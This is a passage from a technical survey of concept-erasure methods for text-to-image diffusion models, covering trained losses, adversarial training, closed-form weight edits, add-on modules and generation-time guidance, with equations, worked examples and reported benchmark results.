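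$$L_{\mathrm{CA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert\mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,a,t)\big)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c,t)\rVert\right]$$

The factor $w_t$ weights the time steps. The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the anchor's prediction as a constant, so training moves the target's prediction towards the anchor's and not the other way round. It also saves memory, because one network can supply both predictions without a stored frozen copy.

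To replace Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 images from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts and trained the model to make the same predictions for both versions. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", this could damage the model's ability to generate cats in general, so the full loss also includes the standard training loss on the cat images. A simpler variant pairs the Grumpy Cat captions with the ordinary cat images and continues standard training. It took longer to converge and did worse on some characters, such as Nemo.

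The same procedure works on memorised training images, with paraphrased captions as anchors. Across eight memorised images, the share of outputs that closely resembled the original fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. But the method erases only what its prompts cover. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and they had to erase that title separately. Erasing Van Gogh also made the model's paintings in the style of Monet slightly worse.

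Kumari and colleagues found their method robust to the choice of anchor, but they tried only two alternatives for Grumpy Cat, "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family. Bui and colleagues compared seven anchors for each target. They used 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles, and generated 500 images of each to test which concepts a model could still generate. A synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but also erased the target least. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best results in all five groups came from a close relative of the target, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck.

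Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), looks for such an anchor during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\max_{a}\Big[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The inner search picks the anchor with the largest total loss. The first term is large for anchors that look different from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large for concepts that training is currently damaging, which are mostly the target's neighbours. The outer step then moves the target towards the chosen anchor while repairing the anchor. AGE searches over weighted mixtures of words from a vocabulary to avoid trying every word. When the target was nudity, it found anchors including "model", "drawing" and "toy".

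In Bui and colleagues' test on common objects, a classifier still recognised 95.6% of the images of concepts meant to be kept, against 97.6% for the original model and 56.1% for ESD. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by changing only the anchor. Across ten targets, anchors that overlapped with the target left too much of it in place, while distant ones suppressed it strongly but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a "sibling", a concept in the same category without the target's defining features. Celebrities were easier to erase with a range of anchors than objects or artistic styles, so a single default anchor is unlikely to suit every target.

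### Changing fewer weights

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, limits the damage by limiting which weights can change. Fan and colleagues first compute the ordinary training loss on images of the target, $D_f$, and see how strongly it responds to each weight. They then build a mask $m$ that is 1 for the responsive weights and 0 for the rest:

$$m=\mathbb{1}\big(|\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta_0;D_f)|\ge\gamma\big)$$

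With the threshold $\gamma$ set at the median, half of the weights can change and the other half stay fixed. Training then updates the first half so that the model responds to the target concept's prompt as it would to a different concept's prompt. A second loss term, the ordinary training loss on images of other concepts, preserves the model's ability to generate those concepts.

The mask does seem to matter. When Fan and colleagues chose the weights at random instead, the model produced noise for the erased class, and some of its pictures of other classes got worse. But the mask still selects half of the network's weights, and a mask computed only from horse images can include weights that are also important for donkeys. SalUn therefore still needs its preservation term, and *TEA* (2026) found that SalUn preserved image quality poorly when erasing nudity.

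### Training on whole denoising paths

ESD and Concept Ablation compare predictions at single time steps. In *EraseFlow* (2025), Kusumba, Patel and colleagues instead work with the entire sequence of latents from random noise to finished image. They argue that a loss that treats all steps alike is a poor fit, because early steps are uncertain and can lead to very different images, while later ones are nearly determined.

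The method borrows from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to a reward. A GFlowNet learns a policy, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next step from the current state. In a diffusion model, each denoising step already has this form. EraseFlow first generates a path with a safe anchor prompt, such as "fully dressed", and then trains the model to make the same path likely under the target prompt, "nudity":

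$$L_{\mathrm{EF}}=\Big(\log Z+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\theta}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)-\log\beta-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

The first sum measures how likely the model is to follow the anchor's path when it receives the target prompt. The second measures how likely the fixed noising process is to follow the same path in reverse. $Z$ is a learned number that puts the two on the same scale, and $\beta$ is the reward.

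Kusumba and colleagues first had a classifier set the reward by judging how well each image matched the anchor, but this version became unstable and eventually collapsed. They then gave every path from the anchor the same constant reward, which needs no classifier and so makes it easier to erase concepts that no classifier covers. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead erases concepts by optimising a reward, in newer models based on flow matching. A baseline in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD's loss to these models by applying the reversed guidance to velocities, which flow-matching models predict instead of noise.

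Kusumba and colleagues prove that if EraseFlow's loss reached zero on every path, the images for the target prompt would have the same distribution as the original model's images for the anchor. Concept Ablation aims for the same result with a different kind of training. EraseFlow's 20 training iterations are unlikely to bring the loss to zero on every path. In the paper's own test, an attack with altered prompts still recovered nudity in 34% of cases, compared with 79% for ESD.

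EraseFlow also has no preservation term. It relies on the anchor paths and very short training, and it stops generating new paths after a set number of rounds to keep the model from drifting. Its images for everyday captions scored slightly better on FID than the original model's, so a preservation term isn't always necessary when the weights change little. However, everyday captions are a weak test of whether the method preserves concepts close to the erased one.

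### Adversarial training

The losses so far use prompts that someone chose in advance, but a model that draws no horse for "horse" may still draw one for some other input. Adversarial training deals with these inputs as well. In general form, it is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{c'\in\mathcal{N}(c)}\;A(\theta,c')$$

$A(\theta,c')$ measures how strongly the model with weights $\theta$ still produces the target given the input $c'$, and $\mathcal{N}(c)$ is the set of inputs the search may consider. The inner search looks for the input that brings the target back most strongly, and the outer step changes the weights so that this input no longer works. The two steps alternate because each change to the weights can make a different input effective. AGE has the same mathematical form, but its inner search looks for a concept to use as an anchor and protect.

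*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to ESD. Its method, AdvUnlearn, is slightly more general than a min-max problem, because the search and the update use different losses that needn't be exact opposites. Combining adversarial training directly with ESD reduced an attack's success rate on nudity from 73% to 43%. But image quality fell much more than it had with ESD alone, with FID rising from 16.7 in the original model to 18.2 with ESD and 26.5 with the combination.

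Zhang, Chen and colleagues put this down to ESD's loss, which has no means of preserving image quality when the adversarial search adds further pressure. They therefore added a preservation term over a set $R$ of harmless prompts:

$$L_{\mathrm{Adv}}=L_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r\in R}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,r)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,r)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

In this loss, $c'$ is the input that the search found, and $\gamma$ is now the weight of the preservation term. AdvUnlearn also trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which gave a better balance between robustness and quality. In Kusumba and colleagues' comparison, AdvUnlearn reduced the success rate of a nudity attack to 17% and raised the FID from the original model's 18.9 to 21.6. The attack result somewhat overstates the method's robustness, because AdvUnlearn trains against the same kind of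 attack that the test uses.

STEREO has the same two parts, a search for inputs that still produce the target and an update that erases against them. According to *SuMa* (2025), it withstands an attack called CCE that defeats AdvUnlearn, though its image quality suffers. In one *VisualErase* test, STEREO cut the success rate of every listed attack to 0% except TINA+, which still succeeded 94% of the time. The min-max formula allows this because its inner search covers only the inputs in $\mathcal{N}(c)$, so a model can resist all of them and remain open to another kind of attack.

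### What training costs

Kusumba and colleagues measured the training time and peak memory of several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. RACE, in the third row, is another adversarial method.

| Method | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| EraseFlow | 2.8 minutes | 42.0 GB |
| ESD | 45 minutes | 12.2 GB |
| RACE | 3 hours 45 minutes | 20.9 GB |
| AdvUnlearn | 24 hours | 33.7 GB |

Adversarial training is slow because every update to the weights requires a search first. EraseFlow is fast but needs more than three times as much memory as ESD, even though it uses only 20 of the time steps in each path. A day of computing per concept may be acceptable for nudity, which a developer erases once, but it would be impractical for a company that receives opt-out requests from hundreds of artists.

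The methods also need different data. ESD needs only the concept's name, while Concept Ablation uses generated images and an anchor concept. SalUn needs images of the target and of what the model should still be able to draw. AdvUnlearn needs a collection of harmless prompts, and AGE needs a vocabulary to search. Generated images are easy to produce, but someone still has to decide what they should show.

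The effort of tuning is harder to measure. Every method has at least one numerical setting that trades erasure against damage, and good values vary with the task. EraseFlow, for example, stops drawing new anchor paths at round 21 for nudity, 11 for details such as logos and 1 for artistic styles. Its training becomes unstable when the logarithm of the reward is 1 or less.

Training settings also vary between papers that test the same method. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 steps at ten times that rate. Such choices may explain why ESD's results differ so much from paper to paper. On the same ten kinds of object, Gandikota and colleagues found that a classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, while Fan and colleagues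 reported 0.6%, which left little room for SalUn, at 0.2%, to improve on ESD.

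## How can a concept be erased by solving an equation once?

The keys and values in cross-attention are weight matrices multiplied by text embeddings, so a developer who knows what key and value the word "horse" should have can calculate matrices that produce them without generating any images. Kim and Qi write these closed-form methods in a shared form, as least-squares problems, the same kind of problem as fitting a straight line to data points. UCE, by Gandikota and colleagues, is the standard version, and most later methods build on it.

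### The UCE equation

UCE needs the embeddings of the targets, $c_i$, of their anchors, $a_i$, and of the concepts to preserve, $p_j$. Let $W_0$ be one of the old key or value matrices, and write each embedding as a column, so that the matrix turns $c$ into $W_0c$. The new matrix $W$ should give each target the output that its anchor used to have and leave the outputs of preserved concepts as they were:

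$$L(W)=\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0a_i\rVert_2^2+\sum_j\lVert Wp_j-W_0p_j\rVert_2^2$$

Like many training losses, this one has an erasure part and a preservation part, but it compares keys or values instead of predicted noise. It is a quadratic function of $W$ and has no false minima, so it is enough to find where the gradient is zero:

$$2\sum_i(Wc_i-W_0a_i)c_i^{\top}+2\sum_j(Wp_j-W_0p_j)p_j^{\top}=0$$

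Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)=\sum_i W_0a_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j W_0p_jp_j^{\top}$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the new matrix:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_0a_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j W_0p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add an artificial preserved concept along every coordinate axis. Giving these concepts weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda W_0$ to the first bracket and $\lambda I$ to the second, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This pulls $W$ towards $W_0$ equally in all directions. If these are the only preserved concepts, the formula becomes that of TIME, an earlier method for changing a model's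 default assumptions, such as that roses are red. Gandikota and colleagues warn that using TIME to make a model draw more female doctors might also change the teachers it draws.

The 32 key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 all receive the same text embeddings, so the same inverse can be used for all of them. They make up 2.23% of the U-Net's weights, according to Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a variant, LocoEdit, that edits only the layers most responsible for the target.

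### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the old matrix is the identity, so every output equals its input. The target, horse, is $(1,0)$ and its anchor, animal, is $(0,1)$. Donkey, at $(0.8,0.6)$, is on the preserve list, but someone forgot to list zebra, at $(0.6,0.8)$. Without the $\lambda$ term, the formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\1.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.333\\1&-0.333\end{pmatrix}$$

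The last column of the table shows what happens with $\lambda=0.1$.

| Concept | Old output | New output, $\lambda=0$ | New output, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (target) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.193, 0.807) |
| Donkey (preserved) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.660, 0.740) |
| Zebra (not listed) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.067, 0.333) | (0.789, 0.611) |

With $\lambda=0$, the outputs for horse and donkey match their targets exactly, but the output for zebra moves a long way and ends up close to the old output for horse. This happens because donkey is held fixed, so moving horse one way moves a concept on the other side of donkey the opposite way. The $\lambda$ term reduces the damage to zebra, but it leaves horse partly in place and shifts donkey. Adding zebra to the preserve list would create three constraints, of which the matrix can satisfy only two exactly, and the least-squares solution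 would miss all three by a little.

A space of 768 dimensions has more room. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time and with no explicit preserve list, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average. Its accuracy on the other nine was 79.8%, slightly higher than the 78.2% it scored on the original model's images. But when they erased ten artists, the styles of 100 others who were neither erased nor on the preserve list stayed almost unchanged only if that list contained at least 500 artists.

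### Embeddings that still produce the target

The edited matrix in the example can still produce the old output for horse. Solving $Wc'=(1,0)$ gives $c'=(0.25,0.75)$, an embedding that now does what "horse" did before. RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, searches for such embeddings and erases them too. After a UCE edit, it solves

$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_{l}\lVert W_lc'-W_{0,l}\,c\rVert_2^2+\mu\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$$

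where $l$ runs over all the key and value matrices and $\mu$ is a small weight. A single embedding has to suit every matrix at once, so in a real model the match is only approximate. This problem is also quadratic and has its own formula:

$$c'=\Big(\mu I+\sum_l W_l^{\top}W_l\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_l W_l^{\top}W_{0,l}\Big)c$$

RECE then uses $c'$ as a new target in the UCE equation and repeats the cycle. Gong and colleagues ran three rounds for nudity and one for an artist's style. RECE works on the same principle as adversarial training but replaces the slow search with a formula. Given the prompt "nudity", the UCE-edited model drew landscapes and other unrelated images, but the calculated embedding made it draw nudes again.

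Each extra round can damage other concepts. In the example, $c'$ points in nearly the same direction as zebra, so erasing it would disturb zebra further. The term with $\mu$ limits the damage by keeping $c'$ short, since an embedding of zero would leave the matrix unchanged. Gong and colleagues stopped after three rounds because later embeddings no longer produced nudity. Erasing them would only have harmed the model. On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 186 in those made after UCE and 66 in those made after RECE. The FID between the edited and original models' images for everyday captions rose from 1.82 with UCE to 2.82 with RECE.

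The calculated embeddings inherit the biases of the word they start from. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity", almost all showed women. So RECE reduced the number of exposed female body parts from 204 to 8, but the number of exposed male body parts only from 56 to 10.

### Changes that leave preserved concepts alone

In the last column of the table, donkey moved even though it was on the preserve list. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a CVPR paper, calculate how far this happens. Let $\Delta W=W-W_0$ be the change, and let $N$ be the matrix that the UCE formula inverts. With a single target $c$, every other embedding $p$ then moves by

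$$\lVert\Delta W p\rVert_2=\frac{|c^{\top}N^{-1}p|}{c^{\top}N^{-1}c}\,\lVert\Delta W c\rVert_2$$

In the example with $\lambda=0.1$, the fraction for donkey is 0.17, so donkey moves 17% as far as horse. The formula also applies to zebra, since $p$ does not have to be on the list.

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that UCE's error on preserved concepts can never be zero, and offers a proof. This is slightly overstated, because if the only preserved concept in the example were at $(0,1)$, at right angles to the target, even the version with $\lambda$ would leave it exactly in place. But the embeddings of related words do overlap, and then the error is not zero.

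#### SPEED

SPEED removes the error by restricting the change to the null space of the preserved embeddings, meaning the directions at right angles to all of them. For donkey, the only such direction is $(0.6,-0.8)$. A change whose rows all point that way gives zero when multiplied by donkey's embedding, whatever it does to horse. The program finds these directions with a singular value decomposition, builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto them, and solves

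$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert(W_0+\Delta P)C-W_0A\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $C$ are the targets and those of $A$ their anchors. The loss no longer needs a preservation term, because that error is zero by construction.

Every independent concept on the preserve list removes one direction from the null space. With both donkey and zebra on the list, the two-dimensional example has no directions left, so horse can't be erased. A long list causes the same problem in a real model. AlphaEdit, a null-space method for language models, avoids this by also using directions in which the preserved concepts have only small components, but this lets those concepts move again.

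Li and colleagues instead shorten the list of concepts to preserve. They first calculate an edit without preserving any concepts, measure how far it would move each candidate, and keep only the candidates it would move more than average. They then add slight variations of these concepts to the list. Their method, SPEED, also holds fixed the embeddings of the empty prompt and of the marker that begins every prompt, because every image depends on them.

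The choice of list mattered more than the constraint. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, they measured the FID between images in the styles of four other artists made before and after the edit. The null-space constraint alone gave an average of 50.4, compared with 44.5 for UCE. Holding the two fixed embeddings in place lowered the null-space average only to 48.2. Filtering the list lowered it to 38.0, and adding the variations to 29.4.

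#### Double Projections

Zhang and colleagues use the null space too, but they also constrain the anchor. Their first projection replaces the target with the nearest point in the space spanned by several safe concepts, the columns of a matrix $S$:

$$a=S(S^{\top}S)^{+}S^{\top}c$$

The symbol $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which works even when the safe concepts overlap completely. An anchor close to the target usually requires a smaller change to the weights. The second projection finds the smallest change in the null space that sends the target exactly to this anchor:

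$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(a-c)\,x^{\top}U^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2},\qquad x=U^{\top}c$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, so $x$ is the part of the target that the preserved concepts don't share. In the example, with animal as the anchor, $x$ is 0.6 and the result is the same matrix that UCE gives without $\lambda$, so zebra still moves to $(1.067,0.333)$. Protecting close neighbours can do more damage to concepts missing from the list, because the more the target overlaps with the preserved concepts, the smaller $x$ becomes and the larger the change.

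Zhang and colleagues compared their method with UCE on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With their method, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8% of images, compared with 7.8% for UCE. The classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. Each target had a single fixed anchor, which makes the first projection unnecessary, so these results test only the second projection.

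Most of UCE's erasure failures came from two objects. Golf balls were still recognised in 56% of images and cassette players in 12%. UCE's code edits only the last token of a name, so with "sphere" as the anchor for "golf ball", the prompt in effect became "golf sphere", and the model kept drawing golf balls. On the other eight objects, the two methods hardly differed, averaging 1.3% for UCE and 0.8% for Double Projections. Double Projections' advantage in preservation is more convincing, because it remains, at 1.9 against 5.0 points, without those two objects.

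### Why preservation is imperfect in practice

Double Projections should leave listed concepts unchanged, yet accuracy on the other objects still fell by 2.4 points. The paper's appendix traces this drop to the text encoder. The constraint protects the embedding that "church" had when the preserve list was built. But in a prompt such as "an image of a church", the encoder's self-attention mixes "church" with the words before it. The encoder also adds a positional embedding that depends on each token's place in the prompt. The denoiser therefore receives a slightly different embedding, and the constraint doesn't cover the difference.

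In the two-dimensional example, if a longer prompt shifts donkey from $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0.75,0.65)$, the edited matrix maps the shifted vector to $(0.867,0.533)$ instead of leaving it unchanged. Listing every possible context isn't feasible, because each independent variation would use up another direction.

Zhang and colleagues suggest editing the embedding layer at the start of the text encoder, where tokens have not yet mixed and have no position. A word's embedding there is the same in every prompt, so the constraint can hold exactly. They did this on FLUX, and accuracy on the other objects fell by only 0.6 points with Double Projections and 2.2 with UCE. (The paper's text gives UCE's loss as 23.9%, but in its table that number is the share of images in which the erased object was still recognisable.)

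### Rotating the weights or making them sparse

UCE, SPEED and Double Projections all add a change to the old weights. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) instead multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the outputs but can't change their lengths or the angles between them. The best such matrix also has a closed form, known from the Procrustes theorem of 1966. Fitting one to horse and donkey in the example sends horse to $(0.14,0.99)$, donkey to $(0.71,0.71)$ and the unlisted zebra to $(0.88,0.48)$. Zebra moves less than with UCE at $\lambda=0$, but donkey now moves too. No orthogonal matrix can send horse to animal and keep donkey fixed, because the angle between horse and donkey differs from the angle between animal and donkey. Several targets make such conflicts worse, since no orthogonal matrix can send two different concepts to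 the same anchor. For that case, the paper replaces exact matches between concepts with an objective for whole subspaces.

Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, address a different problem, that closed-form edits work less well on larger models. The key and value matrices contain 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in its larger successor SDXL. After UCE had erased Van Gogh from SDXL, his style still scored 86% on a CLIP-based accuracy test, and after SPEED it scored 92%. Novello and Tonello suspect that the information about a concept is spread across these large matrices, and that UCE's $\lambda$ term makes matters worse by favouring tiny changes everywhere. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight $w$ in the new matrix:

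$$\min_W\;L(W)+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2+\kappa\sum_{w\in W}|w|$$

The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so no single formula gives the answer. SPACE alternates between a step that reduces the first two terms and a step that moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if the weight would cross it. With a fixed amount of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of −0.05 becomes 0. Novello and Tonello normally use 1,000 rounds, so SPACE does not solve an equation just once. They call the method closed-form because each round applies explicit formulas and needs no images.

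At the end, 80% to 90% of the key and value weights in SDXL are zero, and the edited weights take up about 190 MB compressed instead of 630 MB. Sparsity seems to cause the stronger erasure. The same number of rounds without the penalty left Van Gogh's style in place, and giving UCE's erasure term more weight didn't help either.

However, the penalty applies to the weights, not to the change in them, so it can also delete weights that other concepts need. SPACE reduced Van Gogh's score to 72%, but Picasso's fell from 100% to 58% and Warhol's from 98% to 74%. Concept Ablation, a trained method, reduced Van Gogh's score to 76% and left Picasso's at 82% and Warhol's at 92%. Novello and Tonello say that SPACE achieves the best balance between erasure and preservation, but these figures don't support that claim when a single artist is erased.

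### How fast are closed-form edits?

Gong and colleagues timed one edit on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Li and colleagues timed the erasure of 10 and 100 celebrities.

| Method | Type | One edit (RTX 3090) | 10 celebrities | 100 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
| RECE | Closed-form, repeated | 3.4 s | 2.5 s | 11 s |
| SPEED | Closed-form | – | 3.8 s | 5.0 s |
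| MACE | Closed-form and trained | – | 207 s | 1,736 s |
| Concept Ablation | Trained | 1,400 s | 900 s | 9,000 s |
| ESD | Trained | 3,720 s | – | – |

On the RTX 3090, UCE was more than 1,000 times faster than Concept Ablation and about 3,000 times faster than ESD. Zhang and colleagues likewise report a few seconds for UCE and Double Projections on an Nvidia 3090, and minutes or hours for methods that need repeated optimisation. The exact ratios depend on the settings (Kumari and colleagues report about five minutes per concept for Concept Ablation), but no plausible settings would close a gap this large. A closed-form edit never runs the denoiser, and each extra target adds only one term to each sum, whereas Concept Ablation's time grew in proportion to the number of celebrities.

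Not every method classed as closed-form is this fast. MACE, which both surveys call closed-form, took almost half an hour for 100 celebrities because it trains an adapter for each one. SPACE takes just under two minutes to run its 1,000 rounds on a newer GPU, the RTX 5090, while Concept Ablation takes 17 minutes on the same GPU.

The measured times also don't include choosing the anchors and preserved concepts. Zhang and colleagues chose their anchors from ChatGPT's suggestions, which included "cucumber" to replace "tench", a fish.

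## What is gained and lost by leaving the model's own weights unchanged?

Training on a loss and solving an equation both overwrite some of the model's weights, so a developer who wants to undo the erasure has to restore an old copy. Add-on modules and generation-time intervention leave the weights unchanged, so the developer can remove the erasure later. Anyone else who has the model's files can also remove it.

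### Low-rank adaptation

Many add-on modules are versions of LoRA, the technique that MACE uses for its adapters. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes LoRA as learning a small correction while the pretrained weights stay frozen. In the notation of Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Core LoRA*, a layer that used to compute $Wx$ now computes

$$y=Wx+BAx$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. The largest key matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 turn an embedding of 768 numbers into 1,280 numbers, so each contains 1,280 × 768 = 983,040 weights. With a rank of 4, $A$ has 3,072 weights and $B$ has 5,120, for a total of 8,192, or 0.8% of the number in the original matrix. But the correction can then move the output in only four directions.

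After training, the developer can keep $BA$ as a separate branch or merge it into the original matrix $W$, as $W'=W+BA$. Both versions give the same output. The merged matrix is no larger than $W$ and takes no extra time to run, but the model no longer contains $W$ itself. MACE merges its adapters, and *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* trains a module for each group of related concepts and then distils them all into one set of weights. *TRACE* (2025) uses one module per concept, which a developer can switch on, switch off or merge.

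A merged adapter is an add-on module only during training. Someone who downloads the finished model gets edited weights, as with ESD, and can subtract the adapter only if they also have $A$ and $B$. A method classed as an add-on module may therefore not preserve the original weights.

### Small modules that stay separate

SPM, the module by Lyu and colleagues, is close to the smallest LoRA possible, with a rank of 1:

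$$y=Wx+(v_{\mathrm{reg}}^{\top}x)\,v_{\mathrm{sig}}$$

The vector $v_{\mathrm{reg}}$ turns the input into a single number that sets the strength of the correction, and $v_{\mathrm{sig}}$ sets the correction's direction. For the key matrix above, the two vectors together hold 2,048 numbers. Lyu and colleagues report that the model grows by as little as 0.05%.

SPM's training loss steers the model away from the target concept, and is the same as the ESD loss when the anchor is the empty prompt. A second term penalises changes to other concepts, which are sampled at random, but less often the more similar they are to the target, because synonyms of the target should disappear too. When the target is horse, this also gives donkey less protection than castle.

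During generation, SPM multiplies its correction by the larger of two scores. One is the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target's name, and the other is the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues added the second score because the CLIP similarity was only 0.46 for a long prompt that ended with "in the style of Van Gogh". The token score for this prompt is 1, so SPM acts at full strength. When a prompt only implies the target, as "a jockey at the racetrack" implies a horse, the token score is 0 and the strength depends on CLIP alone.

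Because an SPM is separate from the weights, it can move between models. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used them without retraining in community models derived from it. The layers must match in size for the two vectors to fit.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small "eraser" network after every cross-attention layer, with 0.37% as many weights as the U-Net. The eraser works on image features instead of text embeddings. Huang and colleagues argue that methods that only break the link between a word and its image can miss paraphrases, so a model with "car" erased can still draw a jeep.

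The eraser is trained with the ESD loss and two added components. The first uses attention maps to find where the target appears and penalises any correction outside that area. The second is adversarial training. The eraser was tested on ten kinds of object, erased one at a time, using paraphrased prompts and a detector to check whether the objects still appeared.

| Version | Erased object detected | Other objects detected |
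|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| ESD loss, all weights trained | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| ESD loss, separate eraser | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Eraser with area penalty | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Eraser with adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Eraser with both | 17.6% | 82.1% |

The methods in the second and third rows use the same loss and differ in whether the original weights change, so the comparison is unusually fair. The separate eraser did better by 4.5 and 2.2 percentage points on the two measures, and the two extra components together added another 17.3 and 4.7 points. Most of Receler's advantage over ESD therefore comes from how Huang and colleagues trained the eraser, not from keeping it separate.

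### A gate that opens only for the target

A module that acts on everything can harm whatever else is in the picture. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, deal with prompts such as "a portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", where only one of the two people should disappear. Their module, GLoCE, processes the features $X$ at each position in the image separately:

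$$f(X)=\big(1-s(X)\big)X+s(X)\,(PX+b)$$

$$s(X)=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big(\lVert V^{\top}(X-\beta)\rVert_2^2-\gamma\big)\Big)$$

The gate $s(X)$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the module leaves the features unchanged, and at 1 it replaces them with $PX+b$. The matrix $P$ removes the features' directions that carry most of the target and keeps only what fits the anchor, while $b$ shifts their average towards the anchor's.

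The gate first subtracts $\beta$, the average features of a general concept such as "a celebrity", which leaves whatever sets this face apart from an ordinary celebrity's. The columns of $V$ are the directions in which the target stands out most, so the squared length measures how strongly the target is present. $\gamma$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ controls how abruptly the gate opens around it. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the gate opens and equals 0.5 at the threshold.

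Lee and colleagues compute all these values from a few generated images, using formulas instead of training. GLoCE is therefore both an add-on module and a closed-form method, which are separate strategies in the three-axis scheme.

The gate does much to preserve concepts that should remain. Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities and tested prompts that named one of them together with someone who should remain. With the gate, a face classifier recognised the erased person in 1.17% of cases and the other person in 95.17%. Without it, the figures were 0.67% and 74.83%. A much stricter gate threshold raised recognition of the remaining person to 97.83%, but also raised recognition of the erased person to 6.5%. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that GLoCE still degrades concepts related to the target.

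The gate in *GRACE* (2026) also uses image features, but it averages them over the whole picture and sets one strength per layer, so it can't treat two faces differently. *Gaussian Core LoRA* uses the prompt, like SPM, and opens its gate when the prompt is close to one of several clusters of known target prompts. Unlike a prompt-based gate, a gate based on image features can respond to a target the prompt doesn't mention.

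### Safe Latent Diffusion

ESD trains reversed guidance into the weights. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), an older method by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, instead calculates it afresh at every denoising step. Let $c_p$ be the user's prompt and $c_S$ a description of what the provider wants to suppress. With the latent and the time step left out, the guided prediction becomes

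$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+s\Big[\epsilon(c_p)-\epsilon(\varnothing)-\mu\big(\epsilon(c_S)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

Without the term containing $\mu$, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The program sets $\mu$ separately for each number in the latent:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon(c_p)-\epsilon(c_S)|\big)&\text{if }\epsilon(c_p)-\epsilon(c_S)<\lambda\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

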